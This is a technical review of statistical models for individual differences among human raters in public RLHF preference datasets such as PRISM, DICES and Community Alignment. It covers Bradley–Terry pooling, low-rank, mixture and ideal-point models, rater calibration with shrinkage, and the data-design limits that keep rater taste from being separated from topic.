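# Latent-variable models of raters in public human preference datasets, and the assumptions the data contradict

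## What does a latent-variable model of raters assume?

A latent-variable model of raters is a statistical model that explains why people judge the same material differently by assigning each person a small number of hidden traits. These traits are called latent variables because nobody observes them directly. The analyst infers them from patterns in the person's judgements, much as a psychologist infers ability from right and wrong answers on a test. Researchers now apply such models to people who rate AI systems' responses, where a hidden trait might be a habit of scoring generously or a taste for short answers.

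Developers use these judgements to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method that was standard around the release of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of instructions and answers. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the reward model's predictions can pass into the language model at this last step.

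### Comparisons, ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of the data are preference pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write each pair as a triplet of a prompt, the response the rater chose and the one they rejected. Some datasets also contain scalar ratings, such as 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike a choice, ratings record how much better one response is than another, but people often find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a calibrated number.

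The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the logistic function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 for the playing strengths of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing and the scores have no natural zero. In a tournament each player simply has a score, whereas a reward model computes r from the text of the prompt and the response, so it can score responses that nobody has judged.

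The formula has no term for the rater. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that the model therefore assumes everyone shares one preference and treats disagreement as noise around it. They add that a popular newer method, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

### What pooling does to disagreement

In an invented example, 60% of raters prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer A with probability 0.2. In a dataset that pools them, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A Bradley–Terry fit converts that rate into a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Fitted separately, the gap is 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority. The pooled model therefore describes a mild preference for A that no rater has. Its gap also differs from the average gap across raters,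 which is 0.76.

The analyst couldn't detect the groups from the pooled rate, since a single gap of 0.49 reproduces that rate exactly. But the single gap gives worse predictions about individuals. Predicting A for every rater would be right 62% of the time, while predicting from each rater's group would be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time.

The groups can still be detected, though, because each rater's judgements are correlated. Suppose every rater judges two pairs and the groups split in the same way on both. If all raters were alike, 0.62² = 38% of them would pick the majority's favourite both times. With the two groups, the share is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 50%. Latent-variable models of raters mostly rely on this kind of excess over what identical raters would produce. An analyst can measure it only if the data include a rater identifier, a code that links all judgements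 by the same person. Some public datasets include one.

With more than two responses, the pooled rates may not fit any single set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting then gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the pooled rates, where the measure of closeness gives more weight to pairs that the dataset compares more often. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the collectors showed.

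In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant offer less of that information. The majority gains slightly from this compromise, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal. If 80% of customers have high incomes and every customer chooses the content more useful to them, the other content wins 80% of comparisons, no matter how much the remaining 20% need the grant information.

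### Five families of model

In 1979, long before language models, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that gives each rater their own parameters. It applies to items that several fallible raters sort into known categories, such as medical images that doctors read for signs of disease. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) describe it in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, each item has a hidden true category, and each rater has an error matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each answer when the truth is "healthy" and when it is "diseased". Fitting the model estimates the categories and the error matrices together.

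Preference models keep the rater parameters but drop the true category, because two people can want different things from an assistant without either being mistaken. It is not always obvious whether a task has one truth for everyone or a truth for each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a diagnostic for this.

The simplest family of preference models, *rater offset and slope*, changes only how each rater uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, writes the score that rater u gives to response i as

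score = αᵤ · r(i) + βᵤ + noise

The offset βᵤ is the rater's baseline, which is high for a generous rater. The slope αᵤ is how many points the rater's score rises when the shared reward r rises by one unit, so it is low for a rater who scores every response between 60 and 70. Raj places the approach in the tradition of psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, where Rasch's 1960 model and the item-response theory that followed have parameters for difficulty and for how sharply responses discriminate. A pooled fit uses the same offset and slope for everybody, and the resulting "average rater" matches no individual.

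The offset cancels out in comparisons, leaving only the slope. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the formula as σ(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where a rater whose slope γᵤ is close to zero chooses almost at random. If all slopes are positive, all raters rank the responses in the same order, so this family of models cannot represent differences in taste.

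The *low-rank* family makes that room. All raters share a few reward functions, and each rater's own reward is a weighted sum of them:

rᵤ(i) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · rₖ(i), for k = 1, …, K

One shared function might reward brevity and another warmth. The weight wᵤₖ is how much rater u cares about function k. *LoRe* (2025) uses this structure because each rater judges only a few pairs. The model learns the shared functions from all raters' judgements, and a new rater needs only a new set of weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) represents each response with 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward for each rater would need 4,096 parameters. With eight shared functions, each rater needs only eight weights.

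Eldagla and colleagues also split each rater's weights into two terms, wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ, where w̄ is shared by the whole population and δᵤ is specific to one rater. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single model for everyone, and any drop in accuracy measures how much knowing the individual rater helps. *LoRe* requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, whereas Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one rater can reward what another penalises.

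In their version, the shared functions are no longer identifiable, so even unlimited data would not determine them uniquely. An analyst can blend the functions into new ones, adjust the weights to compensate, and get the same predictions for every rater. Labeling one function "brevity", for example, therefore requires evidence from outside the fit.

In a *mixture* model each rater belongs to one of a few hidden types:

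P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ πₖ · σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

Type k has share πₖ and reward function rₖ. The invented case above is a mixture of two types with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If the data include rater identifiers, a single type has to account for all of a rater's judgements. *MiCRo* (2025) relaxes this requirement by assigning a type to each comparison instead of each rater and letting the shares vary with the prompt, so one rater can count as different types on different questions.

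*Ideal-point* models come from the psychologist Coombs. They place raters and responses in the same space, and a rater likes a response more the closer it lies to that rater's preferred point aᵤ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(‖B − aᵤ‖² − ‖A − aᵤ‖²)

If length were the only dimension, a rater whose ideal is 200 words would prefer a 250-word answer to one of 50 or 600 words. Political scientists use the same geometry for voters and candidates. In *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) describe the usual practice as a Euclidean space of one to three dimensions, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces *PAL* back to that tradition. In *PAL*, Chen and colleagues learn the space by transforming a language model's internal representation so that distance tracks human judgement, and they treat each rater's point as a weighted average of a few prototype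 points. They call this mixture modelling, although each rater is a blend of prototypes rather than a member of one type.

In a fixed space, an ideal-point model is a low-rank model with one extra shared function, −‖x‖², to which every rater gives the same weight. Multiplying out the squares turns the gap inside σ into (‖B‖² − ‖A‖²) + 2aᵤ · (A − B). The first term is the same for all raters. The rater's point enters only through the second term, a weighted sum of coordinates, as in a low-rank model. Evidence for ideal points in particular has to come from the extra function, which makes liking peak and then fall.

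The *hidden-context* family is the most general of the five. Hidden context is anything that influenced a judgement but is missing from the data that the model receives. Siththaranjan and colleagues write z for the context and u(A, z) for the value of response A in it:

P(A preferred to B) = share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), with ties counting half

When a dataset pools people anonymously, the rater's identity is hidden context. So are the instructions the rater received, and the day of the week if it affects answers. If z is only independent, bell-shaped noise on each response's value, the formula becomes the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a method that needs no rater identifiers and estimates a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of recovering z. A wide distribution suggests that something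 unrecorded affects how people judge the response.

### What would contradict the assumptions

All these formulas simplify people, and each simplification rules out certain observations.

A pooled fit to ratings assumes a *common scale*, on which a 70 from one rater means the same as a 70 from another. Raters would contradict this assumption if they put the same responses in the same order but persistently gave them different levels or spreads. Such differences are clearest in a crossed design, in which many raters judge the same items. Offset-and-slope models correct only linear differences between raters. They cannot correct for a rater who uses only 0, 50 and 100, or for two raters who answer different questions, one scoring politeness and the other accuracy. The second case is an example of what survey researchers call measurement non-invariance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*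 (2026) warns that asking raters to repeat some items will not reveal that they are answering different questions, because each rater can be perfectly consistent.

A single set of scores also implies *one shared ranking*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Raters who reliably order the same responses in opposite ways contradict the assumption that the ranking is shared. Cycles contradict the assumption that there is a ranking, but a cycle in pooled rates can come from differences between raters alone. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, although every rater has a consistent ranking. With equal numbers of each comparison,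 the best Bradley–Terry fit would give the three responses equal scores and predict a 50% preference rate for every pair.

A cycle in one rater's own repeated choices would be a more serious problem, because low-rank models, ideal-point models, and mixtures that assign each rater one type still give each rater a ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests that such cycles might occur because different attributes can dominate different comparisons.

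Low-rank and ideal-point models assume that *few dimensions* are enough. The limit has to be tight for the claim to have content. Zeitlin and Coupette, who extend earlier results to a wider class of distance measures, prove that any set of rankings by n people of m alternatives fits exactly into a space of min(n, m − 1) dimensions. Four dimensions will reproduce whatever a hundred raters think of five responses. A good fit to the judgements used in fitting thus proves little. The relevant figure is held-out accuracy, the share of judgements kept out of fitting that the model predicts correctly, and the assumption would be in trouble if that figure kept climbing as the analyst added dimensions. (Zeitlin and Coupette also note a growing body of work that finds low-dimensional Euclidean space a poor fit even for politics.)

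A mixture model set to find four *discrete types* of rater will usually return four, even if tastes in the population vary smoothly, so this result doesn't establish that the types are real. They are less likely to be real if the raters' estimated traits form one cloud with no gaps, or if the groups change membership when the analyst refits the model on a different half of the data.

An ideal-point model assumes that each rater has one ideal point and likes answers less the farther they are from it. No single point on a length scale can represent a rater who likes very short and very long answers but dislikes everything in between. Liking that keeps rising along the scale is weaker evidence against the model, because an ideal point far outside the range of the data would produce the same pattern. The assumption is even harder to test in a learned space, because a flexible transformation may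 place the very short and very long answers close together.

Shrinkage introduces the assumption that *rater effects are bell-shaped*. It pulls a rater's noisy estimate towards the population average, more strongly when that rater has little data. In Raj's version, the rater's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. This rule minimises expected squared error when both the traits and the errors are normally distributed. A skewed or two-peaked distribution of traits would contradict the assumption, as would a handful of extreme raters, whose estimates shrinkage would pull too far towards the average.

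*Independence given the latent variables* means that once a rater's traits are fixed, one judgement doesn't help predict the next. The Dawid–Skene model makes a similar assumption when it multiplies the probabilities of different raters' answers, which is valid only if nothing but the item's true category links them. Correlation that remains after the fit suggests the assumption is false, for instance if judgements within one conversation agree more than the rater's traits predict. Fang and colleagues point out a less obvious part of the assumption, that the choice of which items to compare must not depend on how good they are. Data in which raters steer the conversation themselves could easily violate this condition.

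The models also assume *stable raters*. Chew and colleagues separate a rater's lasting tendencies from situational noise, such as fatigue or distraction, that changes between sessions. Even a perfectly stable rater who prefers A with probability 0.9 on every occasion will agree with an earlier choice only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Agreement well below the level the fitted model implies would contradict stability, as would agreement that falls as the time between the two judgements grows. But according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, low consistency can come from non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a real view, or from preferences constructed on the spot, and a simple repeat check cannot tell these apart.

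Finally, any model that predicts judgements from the prompt, the response and perhaps the rater assumes that *the recorded inputs suffice*. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that this is almost always false. One of their examples is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. If the two parts are merged without a label for which criterion applied, the same pair of responses can have opposite winners for a reason no longer recorded in the data. A variable left out of the model contradicts the assumption if it still predicts judgements after the model is fitted. Adding a rater identifier accounts for who made each judgement, but not for the instructions that person was following.

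## Which public datasets can support such a model?

Most of these models need a rater identifier, and some well-known datasets have none. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, usually called HH, contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 people. The average of nearly 1,500 per person is far higher than in any other dataset in this section. But HH does not record who made each comparison, so an analyst cannot estimate anyone's traits from it.

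Even with rater identifiers, the analyst has to separate a rater's taste from the effect of the items they judged. How well this works depends on overlap, meaning how often different raters judge the same items.

Raters in PRISM judged almost none of the same items, because they wrote their own prompts and scored the answers of 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). For DICES, large groups of people judged whether the same chatbot conversations were safe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Its two parts are named after the number of conversations in each, 350 and 990. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, mixes prompts that many raters saw with prompts that the raters wrote. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Those ratings cover users'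 requests to an AI system, not the system's responses.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Judgements per rater | Overlap between raters | Response format | Rater identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses | 49 scores (mean) | Almost none: 40 identical prompt–response pairs | Slider, 1–100 | Yes |
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 kept) | 350 conversations | 350 | Complete | Yes, no or unsure on 16 questions | Yes |
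| DICES-990 | 173 (160 kept) | 990 conversations | 417 (mean) | 60–70 raters per conversation | Yes, no or unsure on 24 questions | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 67 (median) | At least 10 raters on each of 2,582 prompts | Best of four responses | Yes |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 prompts | 150 | Complete | Scale, 0–100 | Yes |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | 1,473 (mean) | None: one rater per prompt | Better of two responses | No |

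The means are totals divided by the number of raters, and the DICES-990 mean includes the 13 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues later removed. PRISM is usually reported as having 1,500 participants, but 104 of them completed only the opening survey.

### Taste or topic?

In the invented grid below, two raters each choose between a detailed and a brief answer. Each rater judges answers only on the topics they asked about, as in PRISM.

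| | Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Abortion law | Gun law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | detailed | detailed | ? | ? |
| Ben | ? | ? | brief | brief |

Ana may like detail and Ben may not, or they may have identical tastes, with everybody wanting detail in a recipe and brevity on a contested law. Both accounts fit the four observed choices perfectly, but they make opposite predictions for all four empty cells.

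Suppose the strength of a preference for detail is gₜ + dᵤ, where gₜ belongs to the topic and dᵤ to the rater. Ana's choices give information only about the sum g(recipes) + d(Ana), and Ben's only about g(laws) + d(Ben). More choices from Ana about recipes would make the estimate of her sum more precise, but would not separate the topic term from the rater term. A fitted model will still return a value for each rater, but that value depends on how the analyst set the model up. The whole difference between the two sums will be assigned to topic if the model shrinks rater terms towards zero and leaves topic terms free, and to the raters if the model has no topic terms.

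A crossed design would settle the question by filling in the empty cells. Partial overlap can also work. If a third rater judges both a recipe and a law, their ratings give an estimate of the difference between topics. If topic and rater effects are additive, that estimate is enough to compare Ana with Ben, even though they never judge the same item.

PRISM has some links of this kind. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something connected to the participant's values and two on something controversial. Most raters therefore cover several topics. A reward model that takes the text as input can also treat two similar prompts as nearly the same item. But comparing raters this way assumes that the model measures similarity correctly and that a rater's taste in one topic carries over to another.

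PRISM participants rarely scored the same response to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which at least two people did, and 26 of these involve only two people. The 40 cases contain about 110 of the dataset's 68,371 scores. Many of the prompts are greetings. In one case, eight people said hello, received the same one-line offer of help and gave it scores from 21 to 100. The highest and lowest scores in each case differ by 35 points on average, so raters clearly disagree about identical text, but there are far too few shared responses to estimate what any one rater likes.

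Matching prompts less strictly gives more data. Kirk and colleagues grouped opening prompts with nearly the same meaning and found 273 groups with an average of 3.8 prompts each, or roughly 1,030 of the 8,011 opening prompts. Fourteen participants, half of them religious and half not, asked whether God exists. They mostly saw different answers, because the models generated new ones for each conversation. They also chose to ask the question, so they are not a random sample of raters.

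Another option is to treat the 21 language models as the items. The average participant scored 14 of them, so overlap between raters is high. Kirk and colleagues warn, however, that topic can distort such comparisons. In their example, if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about them, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. Topic choice in PRISM does depend partly on the rater. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and women and non-binary participants talked more about gender than men did. To limit the distortion, Kirk and colleagues compared models only on opening prompts from 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. These participants still chose their own topics within each type.

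If one PRISM participant always gives lower scores than another, that person may use the slider more harshly, or may ask about things that all the models handle badly. Kirk and colleagues conclude that PRISM's data cannot separate these two explanations. Rescaling each person's scores to a common average would correct the harshness, but it would also erase genuine dissatisfaction.

The opening turns of PRISM conversations are safer than the later turns for estimating differences between raters. In the opening turn, participants scored up to four responses from different models. The model with the highest score then supplied both responses in every later turn. A rater's taste therefore partly determined what that rater judged next. This breaks the condition, described by Fang and colleagues, that the choice of comparisons must not depend on how good the items are. Responses in later turns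 are also more alike, and their scores are closer together.

### What PRISM's own regression measured

Kirk and colleagues also tested how far simple properties of a response explain its score. They ran a linear regression on 30,049 responses from opening turns, with seven features of the text:

- Each additional 100 characters went with a score 2.7 points higher.
- A numbered or bulleted list went with 7.2 more points, and a closing question with 2.6 more.
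- Line breaks went with 10.8 fewer points and refusals with 9.0 fewer.
- Responses that named their own model or developer scored 3.6 points lower, and those with a phrase such as "As an AI" scored 2.3 points lower.

All seven effects are statistically clear because the sample is so large, but the regression explains only 5.6% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.056, which Kirk and colleagues round to 0.06).

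The regression has no terms for the rater, the prompt or the model that wrote the response, and its features don't capture whether an answer was correct or relevant. The unexplained 94% of the variance therefore mixes all of these with noise in how people place the slider, and shouldn't be read as personal taste. Kirk and colleagues recommend adding terms for participants, models and conversations in later work, but even those would not fully separate raters from topics, for the reason shown in the grid.

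### What the crossed datasets measure

The crossed datasets avoid the topic problem, but they record a narrower kind of judgement. DICES raters read a conversation of up to five turns, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and assessed the chatbot's last reply. Since every rater in DICES-350 judged the same 350 conversations, an analyst can see whether one rater calls more of them unsafe than another does. The answers show a rater's threshold for harm, perhaps with different thresholds for different kinds of harm, but little about whether the rater likes warm or concise answers.

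The way Aroyo and colleagues combined the answers can also exaggerate differences between raters. They count a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to any of the 16 questions. If a rater had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, that rater would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With a 0.5% chance, the figure would be 8%. A small difference in carefulness could therefore look like a large difference in values. The dataset includes the separate answers, so an analyst can model those instead.

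PluriHarms has a finer scale and a fixed reference point at each end. A question about the weather in Seattle marks 0 and a request for help with child trafficking marks 100. These anchors should reduce differences in how people use the scale, although raters could judge the middle according to their own values. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, with 64% of the selection aimed at the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale. This makes differences between raters easier to detect, but raters probably disagree more about these prompts than they would about ordinary requests to an AI system.

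A full grid also contains less independent information than its size suggests. DICES-350 has 104 × 350 = 36,400 overall safety ratings after exclusions, but for claims about how people vary, the sample size is closer to 104. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) point out in *GRASP* that each rating is related to the same rater's other ratings and to other raters' ratings of the same conversation, so standard significance tests, which assume independent data, are unsuitable. To compare demographic groups, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave each rater's answers intact, and check how often a random grouping produces a difference as large as the real one.

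### Which raters end up in the data

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters for DICES-350 and removed 19 (15%) after a quality check, leaving 104. They checked for raters who worked suspiciously fast compared with the median of 120 seconds, and for raters who gave every conversation the same label. They also removed 13 of the 173 raters in DICES-990.

Both signs can indicate that someone wasn't reading. But a person who believes that words on a screen rarely do harm might also label all 350 conversations safe, and a person with firm views might decide quickly. In a latent-variable model, these raters would have extreme thresholds. Removing them makes the remaining raters look more alike and cuts off the tail of the distribution. The filtered data are then a poor test of whether rater effects are bell-shaped, because the filter may have removed the raters who would contradict that assumption.

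The check excluded some groups of raters at higher rates than others. Aroyo and colleagues' counts before and after it show that they removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, and we can't tell from them whether the men were less careful or found less to object to. We can't tell from the expert labels either, since the expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

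If the flagged raters are kept, a mixture model could easily produce a "type" of rater who finds everything safe when that type consists of people clicking through. The 43,050 rows that Aroyo and colleagues report for DICES-350 include the 19 flagged raters, so it is sensible to fit the model with and without their rows. A finding that holds in only one of the two fits depends on the judgement about whether to exclude those raters.

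Recruitment can also create false differences. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on a balanced English subset of Community Alignment with about 770 raters. The models did much worse on unseen judgements by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed. However, almost the whole group came from a second wave of recruitment, which was meant to bring in more people with less education. In this subset, a trait that appears to track education might instead reflect anything that changed between the waves.

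### Whether the responses differ enough

A rater's choices can reveal a preference only if the available responses differ in that respect. If every answer to a grieving user is secular, no choice among them can reveal a wish for religious comfort. In a low-rank model, a choice between two responses that barely differ on a shared reward function carries almost no information about the rater's weight on it, so shrinkage leaves the estimate near the population average. Raters can therefore look alike on a dimension only because the responses they compared barely differed on it.

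Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in PRISM, even though its answers come from 21 models. They sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts and checked which values each set covered. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. When they instead asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

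To test how this affects learning, they took PRISM's prompts and original responses, replaced the human choices with those of a language model that always favoured one given value, and fine-tuned other models on the result. The fine-tuned models moved so little towards that value that they beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on the more varied responses won around 70–90% of the time. Since the simulated rater was consistent, the failure points to PRISM's responses rather than to inconsistent people. However, the experiment covers only two broad dimensions of values, and PRISM may still contain plenty of information about tastes in length or tone.

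Community Alignment uses the more varied method. In the opening turn, three of the four responses come from a request for diverse answers, and the fourth is a model's default answer. This gives raters more to disagree about, but the model writing the responses also helps determine which dimensions an analyst can find. The overlap between raters is useful but limited. Ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts make 25,820 comparisons, which is at least 11% of the dataset. From the second turn on, raters always wrote the prompts themselves, so the topic problem returns.

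### Counting judgements and test pairs

The size of a preference dataset depends on whether one counts turns, scored responses or pairs. PRISM has 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored responses, from which Verhoeven and colleagues extract about 57,900 preference pairs. Four scores in an opening turn give up to six pairs, but these are not independent, because a rater who scores A above B and B above C has also scored A above C. If the first two pairs are in the training data and the third is in the test data, the test answer can be deduced from the training data, so it is safer to keep each conversation entirely in one set. In Community Alignment, a choice of one response from four gives only three pairs, because the rater does not rank the other three.

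Comparing test set sizes requires similar care. A test set with 15 pairs per rater can be much larger than one with 225 pairs in total. If it included all 1,396 PRISM raters, it would have 20,940 pairs, while the 225 pairs might come from just 15 people.

If a model's true accuracy is 60% and the pairs are independent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of pairs. That is 0.3 percentage points for 20,940 pairs and 3.3 for 225. With 225 pairs, the measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere from 54% to 66%. Testing two models on the same pairs makes the comparison only somewhat more precise. If exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the 225 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is still about 3 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 2-point gain from knowing the rater.

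Having few raters adds further uncertainty. If the model's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 15 people would have a standard error of about 10/√15 = 2.6 points, even with unlimited pairs from each person.

The larger test is still too small to measure accuracy precisely for any one rater. With 15 pairs per rater, the standard error is 12.6 points, so a rater whose choices the model predicts correctly 60% of the time could plausibly show an accuracy of 35% or 85%. The test can establish that rater-specific terms help on average across many people, but not which people they help. PRISM has little room for more test pairs per rater, because the average rater supplies about 41 pairs, and setting aside 15 for testing leaves 26 for learning that person's taste.

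## Do raters use the rating scale in the same way?

PRISM's slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and Kirk and colleagues hid the number it recorded so that one score would not anchor the next. Nobody told participants what a 70 should mean, so two people who think equally well of an answer may give it different scores.

Raters may also place the slider imprecisely. In 44 cases, a participant scored identical responses from two or more models, almost always side by side. Those scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1, whereas different people's scores for identical text differed by 35. The mean and spread of the differences between one participant's scores imply a typical error of roughly 8 points each time a rater places the slider. That is too small to explain the gaps between people, although participants might be less consistent if they saw the same response again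 an hour later.

These gaps hardly affected Kirk and colleagues' ranking of the 21 models, which was practically the same whether they used raw scores or scores rescaled for each participant. Each participant saw a random selection of models, so generous and harsh scoring habits largely cancelled out. They don't cancel out when the task is to predict one person's score. The problem is clearest in a dataset described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where people rating the movements of simulated robots chose their own scales and could extend them along the way, so a 7 from one rater has no fixed relation to a 7 from another.

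### Offsets, slopes and shrinkage

The offset-and-slope model captures such habits by multiplying the reward model's score by the rater's slope and adding the rater's offset. Suppose a reward model gives three responses the scores 0, 1 and 2. Apart from noise, a rater with slope 10 and offset 50 would score them 50, 60 and 70, and a rater with slope 25 and offset 20 would score them 20, 45 and 70. The two raters agree on the order and on the best response's score, but differ by 30 points on the worst response. A shared calibration that uses their average slope (17.5) and average offset (35) predicts 35 for the worst response, which is wrong by 15 points for both raters.

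A separate line fitted to each rater's scores mostly fits noise when the rater has given only a few scores. Shrinkage instead blends the rater's own estimate with the population average, and a short derivation shows how much weight each should get.

Take the offset alone. A rater's true offset is β, and the rater's own scores give the estimate b = β + e, where e is a sampling error with variance V. Across raters, true offsets vary around a mean μ with variance τ². The blended estimate is ωb + (1 − ω)μ, and its error is ωe − (1 − ω)(β − μ). If sampling errors are unrelated to true offsets, the expected squared error is

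ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

This is smallest when ωV = (1 − ω)τ², which gives

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

With n ratings, V is the noise variance divided by n. If the between-rater variance is 100 and the noise variance is 500, then at 5 ratings V is 100 and the weight is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. At 20 ratings V is 25 and the weight is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If a rater's scores average 16 points below the population's, the model lowers its predictions for that rater by 8 points after 5 ratings and by 12.8 after 20. At 5 ratings, the expected squared error is 100 with either the population average or the rater's own estimate, and 50 with the blend.

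The derivation uses only variances, so no other fixed weighting of b and μ does better on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. The normality assumption is needed only to show that no other kind of rule does better.

An analyst doesn't know τ² but can estimate it. In the example, separate estimates from 5 ratings each would have a variance of about 200. Sampling error contributes 100 of this, which leaves about 100 for real differences between raters. The same steps work for slopes, except that V also depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary within the rater's data.

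### The gain on PRISM

Raj tested this method, which he calls PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), in a single-author workshop paper. He started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, and trained it as a reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons. He then calibrated its output for each of the 1,394 raters who had given at least six scores. To test the calibration, he split each rater's scores into fifths and predicted each fifth from the other four.

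With a single calibration for all raters, the root-mean-square prediction error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 25.52 points. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the error with the single calibration. Resampling whole raters gave a 95% interval of 7.59% to 9.42% for this reduction.

The fitted variances are close to the invented ones above. Raj estimates a between-rater variance of 115.7 for offsets and a noise variance of about 550 (a standard deviation of 23.5). When estimating a rater's offset, the rater's own scores therefore get half the weight after about five scores and roughly 0.9 at PRISM's average of 49. Raters' baselines typically differ from the population's by about 11 points.

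Raters' average scores differ enough for calibration to help, but most of the error remains afterward. Slider imprecision of 8 points would account for only about a tenth of the remaining squared error. The rest presumably includes whatever the reward model fails to capture about the responses and differences in what people want from a response.

With three ratings per rater, shrinkage predicted worse than the common calibration. With five, it predicted better, while separate fits needed 20 to match the common calibration. The ideal weight would do at least as well as the common calibration on average, so the result at three ratings suggests that the estimated weights were far from ideal there.

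### Why the ranking stays the same

None of this changes which of two responses the model predicts a rater will prefer, because offsets cancel when the two are compared and a positive slope cannot reverse their order. Pair accuracy must therefore be the same with the common calibration and with shrinkage, and Raj reports 0.6834 for both.

A rater's slope can stay negative even after shrinkage if their scores tend to fall as the reward model's score rises, and this would reverse their predicted ranking. Raj found one such rater among the 1,394, with a slope of −0.33, and the overall accuracy did not change. That accuracy, 0.6834, is also somewhat inflated because most of these raters supplied comparisons for training the reward model. The reward model's accuracy was 64.0% on raters outside its training data.

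Calibration can still change how confident a prediction is. Raj reports that log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, fell by 5.7% on held-out pairs. The median pair barely changed, and the gain came from a minority of raters. He describes these raters as having unusual offsets, but offsets cancel out, so the improvement has to come from their slopes.

He also reports a larger effect from relabeling preference pairs with the calibrated rewards and training new language models on the relabeled pairs. Pair accuracy on unseen raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But with positive slopes, calibrated and uncalibrated rewards give the same label to any pair from one rater. The gain is therefore more likely to come from replacing raters' noisy choices with the reward model's labels than from correcting how they use the scale.

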